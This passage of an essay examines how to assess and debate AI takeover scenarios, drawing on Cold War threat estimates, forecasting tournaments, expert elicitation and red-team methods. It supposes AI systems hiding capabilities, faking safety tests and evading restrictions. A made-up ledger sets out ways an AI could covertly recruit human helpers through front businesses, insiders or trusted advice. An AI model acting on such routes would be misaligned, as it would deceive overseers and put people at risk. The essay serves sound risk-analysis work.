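Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide because Americans generally did. It also said the analysts dismissed each new weapon as unimportant by itself and missed the combined effect, a weakness that RAND's extinction study shares. Both criticisms were reasonable, but mirror-imaging doesn't explain the missile forecasts very well. The United States had already decided to build more than 1,000 missiles, so an analyst who assumed that the Soviets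 thought like Americans would have made a better forecast.

Team B then concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority, seemed to believe they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose the greatest danger between about 1980 and 1983. It wrote that it had concentrated on what the Soviets were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success". It left out most of the obstacles the Soviets faced, which is the opposite mistake from listing obstacles and ignoring the workarounds. It also rejected the suggestion that a struggling economy might hold the Soviet military back.

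Team B's treatment of missing evidence was worse. American missile submarines were safe because they were hard to find, and the official analysts saw little chance of the Soviets learning to find them within ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without sonar. It found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

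Failing to find a system makes it more likely that the system exists only if finding nothing is more likely when it exists than when it doesn't. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the Soviets have deployed a system, and a 50% chance that American intelligence would miss it if they had. If intelligence finds nothing, the chance that the system exists falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the chance would stay at 20%.

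Team B had better grounds for saying that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) reports that a declassified CIA document describes Soviet technology for tracking submarines without sonar, and that a Soviet submarine once followed an American missile submarine for six days. This falls far short of finding the whole fleet at once, which an attacker would have needed to do to escape retaliation.

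Many of Team B's forecasts failed. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. They never fielded the mobile missile defence it predicted, and their newest missiles were less accurate than it estimated. The CIA history adds that Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending when Team B described a relentless build-up. Even the top of the 1964 missile forecast's range was too low by a factor of about two, and Team B's bomber forecast was too high by about the same factor.

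Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mistakes that American analysts continue to make. Pipes thought events had vindicated him, because later official estimates moved towards his view and President Carter's staff concluded that the Soviets were developing the ability to strike first. The official who had led the opposing team replied that growing evidence of Soviet programmes had already been moving the estimates, but he gave the outside teams some credit for getting analysts to pay more attention to Soviet military doctrine.

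Official agreement shows that Team B was influential, but doesn't show that it was right. Team B had dismissed the idea that the Soviets were mainly reacting to American programmes, calling it another case of mirror-imaging. According to History News Network, former Soviet officials later told interviewers that they had felt insecure even when they had more missiles than the Americans. They had reasons to describe their own side as defensive, but fear would explain much of the same build-up.

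The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) supported outside review, but found that the selection of the team's members had predetermined its conclusions. The two technical teams worked better, with give and take between the sides. Their narrower questions probably helped.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed with the committee about the membership. He thought it sensible to choose people who had disputed the past estimates, since the aim was to learn why those estimates had been too low. He also said that a similar team in 1962 should have consisted of people who doubted the "missile gap", an earlier scare in which analysts greatly exaggerated Soviet missile numbers. This is a good argument if the organisers know which way the current estimates are wrong. By 1976 they didn't know,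 and Garthoff judges that official estimates from then on generally overstated the threat.

### An adversary that can do anything

Team B at least made forecasts that people could check. If analysts assume that an AI system can do anything, every scenario is possible and no observation can count against the assumption. They can say that the system was pretending when it passed a safety test, covered its tracks when nobody found signs of hacking, and wasn't really trying when a defence stopped it.

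Any of these explanations might be right in a particular case, since a capable system could have reasons to hide what it can do. But someone who always has one available can't learn anything from tests. They also can't choose between defences, because every defence fails against the AI they imagine.

Analysts can test a claim that a system is hiding something by stating what it would need in order to hide it, and then looking for that. For example, someone might claim that a system is secretly using a tenth of a data centre's computers. The system might be able to alter the usage logs, but to hide the electricity use it would also have to alter the meter or deceive whoever reads the bill. If the adversary specification includes the ability to change logs but not access to the meter, a normal meter reading is evidence against the claim.

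### Research, weapons and persuasion

Critics complain that takeover scenarios give AI systems whatever abilities the plot requires. These critics focus on the abilities to do research very quickly, build new weapons, and manipulate large numbers of people.

They point out that scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as about seventy years ago, but progress hasn't clearly accelerated. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered Go within about a day by playing against itself, but Go has simple, fixed rules, and a biologist can't learn what a new drug does through self-play.

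The advantage of thinking faster depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments and equipment. A system that thinks 100 times faster would still need just over five years. If thinking took up 95% of the time, the system could finish in about seven months.

Defenders of the scenarios reply that a better thinker needs fewer experiments, and that AI could also speed up building instruments and collecting data. AI systems now do important original research in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. The critics' argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where researchers have to wait for living things to respond.

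A similar argument applies to weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and an AI system building something more advanced would need factories, materials and repeated tests, perhaps in secret. One reply is that engineers work much faster when they already know what to do, as expert players finish a video game much faster than beginners. This is plausible, but the size of the speedup is unclear. One defender of the scenarios estimated that going from roughly human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots would take between a day and five years, and people could prepare very different defences in five years than in a day.

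A better reply is that a takeover may not need new weapons. An AI system might get control of existing ones, or rely on money and allies. Critics can then ask what particular difficulties these workarounds would face.

Manipulation is the easiest of the three abilities to test, and the one on which critics appeal most to history. Leaders such as Napoleon commanded loyalty partly through personal presence, which a system communicating by text or video may lack. The system could work through a human figurehead, but then it would depend on that person, and governments could freeze its money. Defenders answer that people have often ruled through others, and that AI systems get a lot of practice talking to people.

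### Whether intelligence is enough

Grace questions the assumption that a smarter system would overpower people. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average modern American. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to knowledge and organisation that other people built up over centuries.

A system somewhat cleverer than any one person shouldn't be expected to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace also cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

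Grace concedes that AI systems can read much of what humanity has written down, and she guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with each other. The salary comparison is also weak evidence about AI because a clever person, unlike an AI system, can't make a million copies of herself. Grace thinks the total amount of AI labour could determine whether AI systems are able to take over. Systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't, while the equivalent of a million human civilisations probably could.

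Grace's argument about corporations is harder to answer. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do things no individual could, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along. But then anyone arguing that AI will take over has to explain how an AI system would manage without the people it depends on. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

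### Losing to a stronger chess player

People often use a chess analogy when asked exactly how an AI system would win. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain she will lose without being able to predict any of the grandmaster's moves. If she could predict them all, she would play as well as the grandmaster. Yudkowsky has used this argument for many years.

Chess ratings make the point precisely. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should on average score

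1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A 400-point lead gives about 91%, and an 800-point lead about 99%. The formula needs no information about the moves.

The argument is a good reply to the claim that takeover is impossible because nobody can describe every step. It doesn't show that takeover is likely, because it assumes that the AI system is much stronger at this particular contest and that the two sides start in roughly equal positions.

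Chess ratings are based on the results of past games, but no AI system has a record of attempted takeovers on which to base a rating. The starting position also matters a great deal. A beginner who knows the basic checkmates can beat the world champion with a king and queen against a lone king. An AI system with no money, no legal rights and no control over its own power supply may start from a similarly bad position to the champion's, however capable it is.

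Some contests also leave little room for skill. Nobody can reliably beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors grow quickly. The weaker side in a real conflict can also use computers to help, which isn't allowed in chess.

The chess analogy, though, makes the stronger side look too weak in one important way. A beginner at chess knows every move the rules allow her opponent, but people defending against an AI system may lose to a move they didn't know was possible.

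### Defenders improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises that scenario for letting the leading AI system become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely change. In its darker ending, an AI system kills most people with engineered diseases in 2030. Yet the same world has cured cancer, and its AI can cover the prairies with factories. Buterin argues that the world's second-best AI could surely have put better sensors and air filters in people's buildings by then.

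He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these reduce transmission 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles, which is true only near the top of that range. In an unprotected population, each measles case infects about 12 to 18 people, so after a tenfold reduction each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people and the disease would continue to spread.

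The defence wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI system already in a strong position has a reason not to risk an attack that might partly fail. In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with good enough AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic.

Buterin says that his defences work only if the leading system does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need defences. These conditions could fail together, since a system good at hacking or persuasion might use the same skill against several of them. Defenders also have to buy and install their equipment, and he admits that it would be unrealistic to deploy some of it quickly today.

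His criticism is a useful consistency test even for someone who doubts the particular defences. An analyst who gives the attacker 2030 technology should give it to the defenders too or explain why they don't have it.

### Setting limits

Nuclear regulators have to decide how strong an attacker each power plant must be able to stop. The US standard is called the design basis threat, and its public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may split into several teams, carry automatic weapons and explosives, use vehicle bombs and get help from an insider. The exact numbers are secret. Plants don't have to defend themselves against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. The regulator can therefore set a limit without claiming that no stronger attacker exists.

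The assumed limit on an adversary's capabilities can also shift towards what defenders can afford to stop. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had removed some weapons from its draft description of the threat after the industry objected. GAO said this gave the appearance that the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had influenced the description. To avoid this, analysts should write down what the adversary can do before anyone discusses the cost of stopping it.

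*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is a RAND report on preventing the theft of the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. It sets several limits on how capable an attacker is assumed to be, by describing five levels of attacker.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
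| Criminal syndicate | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

With such a scale, two people who disagree about whether a company is secure can ask which of these attackers it could stop. They may find that one was thinking of criminals and the other of a foreign intelligence service.

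An AI system doesn't fit neatly into any row. Suppose the specification describes 2,000 copies of a system, each as good as an expert hacker and 20 times as fast, working for three months. They would do 10,000 years of human work, probably more than the top-priority state operation. But they might have no money, no trained spies and nobody who can enter a building, and copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. They might also start with legitimate access to the developer's computers, which most thieves lack. The specification therefore needs separate entries for the number of copies, their speed, their skills, their access, their money and what they know.

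Physical limits help too, provided that analysts use them to rule out particular methods and not the goal itself. Copying a terabyte of data through a connection that carries ten megabits a second takes about nine days, however clever the system is, but the system could compress the data, find a second connection or persuade someone to carry out a disk. Trying every possible 20-letter password at a trillion guesses a second would take more than 600 million years, but the timing trick described earlier makes this unnecessary.

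Models have sometimes evaded restrictions during tests, so a specification should treat rules built into software as obstacles that might fail.

### Measuring what AI systems can do

Tests can replace some of these guesses, but the results so far are patchy. In their review of experiments on older systems, Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on persuasion came from few studies, narrow experiments or both. The two studies they assessed on whether systems could copy themselves gave conflicting evidence. None of the studies they reviewed gave strong reason to expect its results to hold in real use.

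To measure persuasion, researchers have to say which kind they mean. A system might change someone's mind in a single open argument but achieve little by slipping hints into ordinary conversations over several months. If tests showed this, analysts could specify a system that is highly skilled in open debate without assuming that it could quietly change a whole population's politics.

Many takeover scenarios depend on an insider who agrees to break the rules, so an AI's average persuasiveness may matter less than its effect on the most persuadable person. If a system can approach 100 employees and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one agrees is 63%. But if one in ten of those who refuse reports the approach, the system has only about a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. Researchers could measure how often staff agree and how often they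 report in an exercise.

A specification should divide abilities finely, as the example of hacking shows. In April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Such a leap could mean that a model is better at finding software flaws, at exploiting them, or both. A defender deciding whether to hunt for unknown flaws or fix known ones faster needs to know which.

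A capability test usually shows the minimum a model can do, because testers may not have found the best way to use it. Later models may also do better. Analysts writing a scenario set in 2028 therefore have to extrapolate from test results, and they should say how far. Assuming a few months' progress beyond the latest test needs much less support than assuming five years' worth.

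## How could a debate about an AI threat scenario be made more reliable?

People who agree on an adversary specification can still disagree enormously about whether that adversary would succeed, and arguing for longer may not help. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people who disagreed about AI risk to try to persuade each other, and neither side changed its views much.

### Four months of argument

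The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers gave participants incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that made others' predictions more accurate.

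The experts began more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and stayed that way. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because forecasts about the distant future would not be checked soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

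The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI's performance in tests and competitions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

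The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected every technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy wasn't clearly related to how high they put the long-term risks. An organiser therefore can't settle a debate about takeover by comparing the two sides' records so far. Pooling the forecasts helped more, since the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

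### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to test their competing claims, and agree on the method before seeing the results. The institute tried a version of this in spring 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group a median of 31.

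The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. It also reports that many participants didn't credit the project's arguments for their changes.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", here meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies or demonstrations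 of AI seeking power, while the concerned group would respond most to progress in making AI systems safe.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the organisers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

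Part of the disagreement was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. People debating whether AI "could take over" would miss this difference unless they set a date.

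Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration also report that it led to better questions but that opinions were hard to change. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated. No scholar thought the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody from an abandoned project replied.

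### Getting numbers from experts

Structured expert elicitation turns experts' judgement into numbers without letting the most senior or talkative person decide. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, then answer again.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming that organisations added no new safeguards, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. One expert may have pictured a pandemic and another a financial loss that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different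 routes to the same threshold, so an average may combine answers to different questions.

A later variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) deals with some of this confusion. Each person privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The group then discusses the differences, including any in how they interpreted the question. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree.

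*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 76 people randomly assigned to eight groups. They predicted 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature, and the researchers later compared the predictions with the real figures. Pooled group answers were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved both. Monitoring programmes on the reef soon supply the right answers, but nobody can score estimates of AI takeover this way. The test therefore supports the method without showing that it works for unprecedented events.

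Elicitation is also slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI risks. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms required every expert to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. Two rounds of this take weeks or months. Some researchers hope to replace part of the panel with language models, but *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

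### Imagining that the plan has failed

Unlike these methods, a premortem requires people to look for routes that nobody has mentioned. The leader tells a team that its plan has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down reasons why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. The exercise resembles the "what if" analysis that intelligence agencies use, except that the team attacks its own plan.

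The usual claim for premortems is stronger than the evidence behind it. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 experiment Klein cited found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and the experimenters didn't assess whether those reasons were any good.

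A 2016 experiment that Collins describes comes closer to testing a workaround search. Working in teams, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Some teams did a premortem and others brainstormed, and an expert panel scored their answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious problems that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise.

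Premortems also make people less confident. In a study of 178 students who assessed a plan for a flu outbreak, a premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that imagining failure lowered 53 students' confidence in a cybersecurity plan more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. Neither result shows that the lower confidence was more accurate. People who imagine that an AI system has already taken over may become more worried even if they don't think of a good reason to be.

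In experiments with 2,345 people, people who imagined their own failure tended to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything about it (Gandhi, 2021, *Problems with Premortems*). People discussing AI takeover might similarly blame the system's brilliance when the real cause would be that nobody carried out a check.

An organiser can reduce both problems by asking half the group to imagine that the system tried to take power and failed, and to explain how people stopped it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, calls accounts of how people avert a catastrophe "theories of victory", and notes that researchers have published much less about them than about threats.

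### A procedure

The following procedure combines steps supported by some evidence with others that only seem sensible, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It needs an organiser, a red team to search for workarounds, defenders who think the obstacles would hold, and an arbiter both sides trust.

1. Fix the outcome and the adversary specification. The group writes down what would count as a takeover, by what date, and what the system has and can do. Nobody can then quietly weaken the adversary to save an obstacle, or strengthen it to save a workaround. This may take a day of tedious argument, and the results apply only to that adversary.

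2. Record private probabilities. Each person gives a range and a best guess before any discussion, as in IDEA. This stops people from following whoever sounds surest, since more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. It takes about an hour, and some people will dislike committing themselves to a number.

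3. List the obstacles. This guards against an adversary that can do anything. Each obstacle should be a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the system cannot get money without passing an identity check". The cost is that a long list can make people overconfident, so nobody should revise their probabilities yet.

4. Give the red team a fixed time to search for workarounds to each obstacle. Members write down ideas alone before they pool them. This step targets the habit of stopping at the obstacle, and it is expensive. Four people who spend three hours on each of ten obstacles will use 120 hours.

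5. Let the defenders answer. They can show that a workaround needs something the specification rules out, or name a further obstacle it would meet. The red team gets one reply. This removes workarounds that only sound clever, but it takes nearly as long as the search. Defenders may rely only on defences that people have installed or could realistically install by the scenario's date.

6. Mark each entry as argued, simulated or tested. "Argued" means that the support is reasoning alone, "simulated" that a game or model produced it, and "tested" that someone tried it on real people or systems. The marks stop a vivid story from passing as evidence. They take little time, though a group may find it uncomfortable to see how many entries are only argued. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes a similar scale for company strategies and warns against treating such grades as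 probabilities.

7. Estimate the residual branch. People usually give unlisted routes too little probability, as the fault-tree experiments found, so the organiser asks about them separately. The cost is that nobody can check the answer, and either side can use it to restore the conclusion it started with. Everyone should therefore give a reason for their figure.

8. Record private probabilities again. Each person estimates the whole and the parts, and explains any large difference between the two. This catches the inflation that comes from judging routes one at a time. The organiser reports the median and the spread and doesn't press for agreement, so a reader who wanted one number may be disappointed.

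9. Name observations that would change each side's mind. This targets positions that no evidence could ever count against. Someone then has to make the observations, perhaps a year later, and bring the group back together.

Giving a range for the residual branch is often more honest than giving a single figure. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die where you know only that between one and four sides have a star. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and if you gave a single figure, you would be claiming knowledge you don't have.

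### One obstacle worked through

A sceptic might say that an AI system could not take over because it would need people to act for it. Some sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project similarly expected a "long tail" of tasks to require humans even after AI could do most mental work.

In this made-up example, the group begins by specifying the scenario. A company runs 1,000 copies of the system for office work, and each is as good as a skilled professional at planning, writing and programming. The system has no money, controls no robots and has one year. The company records its messages and reads some of them. The system gets past the obstacle if, by the end of the year, 200 people are regularly doing what its plan requires and nobody who could stop it has realised what the work is for. The sceptics' median estimate of its probability of success is 5%, and the concerned participants'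 is 60%.

The red team searches, the defenders answer, and the arbiter fills in a ledger.

| Workaround | Defenders' answer | Red team's reply | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire people who don't know an AI system is behind the work | It has no money, and banks check identities | It could work through a business that already has both | Argued | Open for ordinary tasks |
| Persuade insiders to help knowingly | Anyone who refuses may report it | It needs only a few | Simulated, in the AI-box games | Open for a few people, fails for 200 |
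| Give good advice until staff act on it routinely | Managers can get a second opinion | They may stop bothering if the advice is nearly always right | Simulated, in a game based on *AI 2027* | Open |
| Use robots instead of people | It controls none, and people would have to build, install and repair them | No answer within one year | Argued | Fails |
| Anything else | | | | 5% to 15% |

Only the robot workaround would remove the need for people, and it fails, so the sceptic was right that this system would need human help. But the other workarounds get that help, and the dispute is now about whether the people would understand what they were helping with. The robot workaround might be worth reconsidering if the specification allowed ten years or a highly automated factory.

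The defenders might add that staff would notice they were dealing with an AI, but this is a weak answer here because the staff already know it. It may be weak in other scenarios too. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment with an older model in which people recognised the AI in about three debates out of four, yet shifted further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. This was a correlation, so the belief may not have caused the shift.

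Next the group estimates each route's chance of supplying all 200 people. Suppose the median estimates are 15% for hiring, 2% for insiders, 20% for advice and 10% for anything else. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%. If they were fully correlated, the chance would be 20%, the figure for the most likely route. The true figure is probably closer to 20%, because the three named routes all depend on the company not reading the system's messages carefully.

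In the second private estimate, the sceptics' median rises to 15% and the concerned group's falls to 40%. They now disagree mostly about whether managers would keep checking advice that had always been good. The company could test this by planting harmless but clearly wrong instructions in the system's advice and counting how many the staff challenge.

Each side then says how likely it thinks each result is and what it would conclude.

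| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the test | 15% | 40% |
| Chance that staff miss most of the planted instructions | 30% | 70% |
| Estimate if staff miss most of them | 36% | 49% |
| Estimate if staff catch most of them | 6% | 19% |

The sceptics' two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is, must average to their present estimate, and they do (0.3 × 36 + 0.7 × 6 = 15). A sceptic who said that bad news would raise her estimate to 36% but good news would leave it at 15% would be inconsistent.

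Whatever the result, this test would reduce the gap from 25 points to 13. Real cruxes may narrow a gap much less, as the Forecasting Research Institute found, though its participants were debating AI risk as a whole, not a single obstacle. Getting past this obstacle would not by itself be a takeover.

### When to stop and who should search

The organiser should choose a stopping rule before the red team starts searching for workarounds, or the team may stop as soon as it likes the answer. The simplest rule is a time limit. Another is to stop after a set number of failures in a row, as Isch and colleagues did when they ended their search for published adversarial collaborations after 50 consecutive papers that didn't qualify. A run of failures is less reassuring in a search for workarounds, because it may only mean that the team has run out of ideas.

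Comparing the findings of two red teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many workarounds both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 workarounds, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list, so perhaps it found half of all the workarounds, which would make 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. Teams that think alike will find more of the same workarounds, which makes the estimate too low, so four is better treated as a minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure how likely the missing workarounds are to succeed.

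Who is on the red team matters as much as how much time they get. Hemming and colleagues note that in many fields, experience and reputation don't predict how well people judge uncertain questions. For the obstacle about human helpers, a fraud investigator, a recruiter and someone who has run a business entirely by email may think of more ways around it than three AI researchers would. The red team should include people who sincerely expect the obstacle to fail, since assigned devil's advocates may be less effective. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting colleagues of a theory's leading supporters when the supporters won't take part. These colleagues may also have less reputation to protect.

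Janssen considers a red team compromised if it reports to the person whose strategy it is testing, or if managers can edit its findings before the board sees them. Similarly, in a debate about AI takeover, neither a company that wants to release a model nor a group that campaigns against the release should control the red team. If the organiser pays for results, it should pay only for workarounds that still work after the defenders have responded, because paying for every idea would produce many bad ones.

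### What to publish

A good red team may produce ideas that would help a criminal or a hostile government. Researchers call true information of this kind an information hazard. But keeping everything secret also does harm, because outsiders can't correct mistakes in a ledger they haven't seen, and defenders elsewhere can't fix weaknesses they don't know about.

The group can keep two versions of its record. The public version would describe workarounds about as generally as the ledger above does, and include the marks, the probabilities and the reasons some routes failed. The restricted version would hold the details, and at least one person from each side of the debate should read it, so that neither side has to trust the other's summary. If a workaround depends on a flaw in a particular company's systems, the company should hear about it first and have time to fix it.

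No single member should decide to publish the details. Suppose ten people know about a dangerous workaround, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If publication needs a majority, the chance is well below 0.1%. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this problem to an auction in which the buyer who most overestimates an item's value wins it. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Someone considering publishing when their colleagues have chosen not to should likewise consider that they may be the one misjudging the danger.

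A vote works only if it happens before the details spread, so the group should agree on who decides, and how, before the red team starts work.
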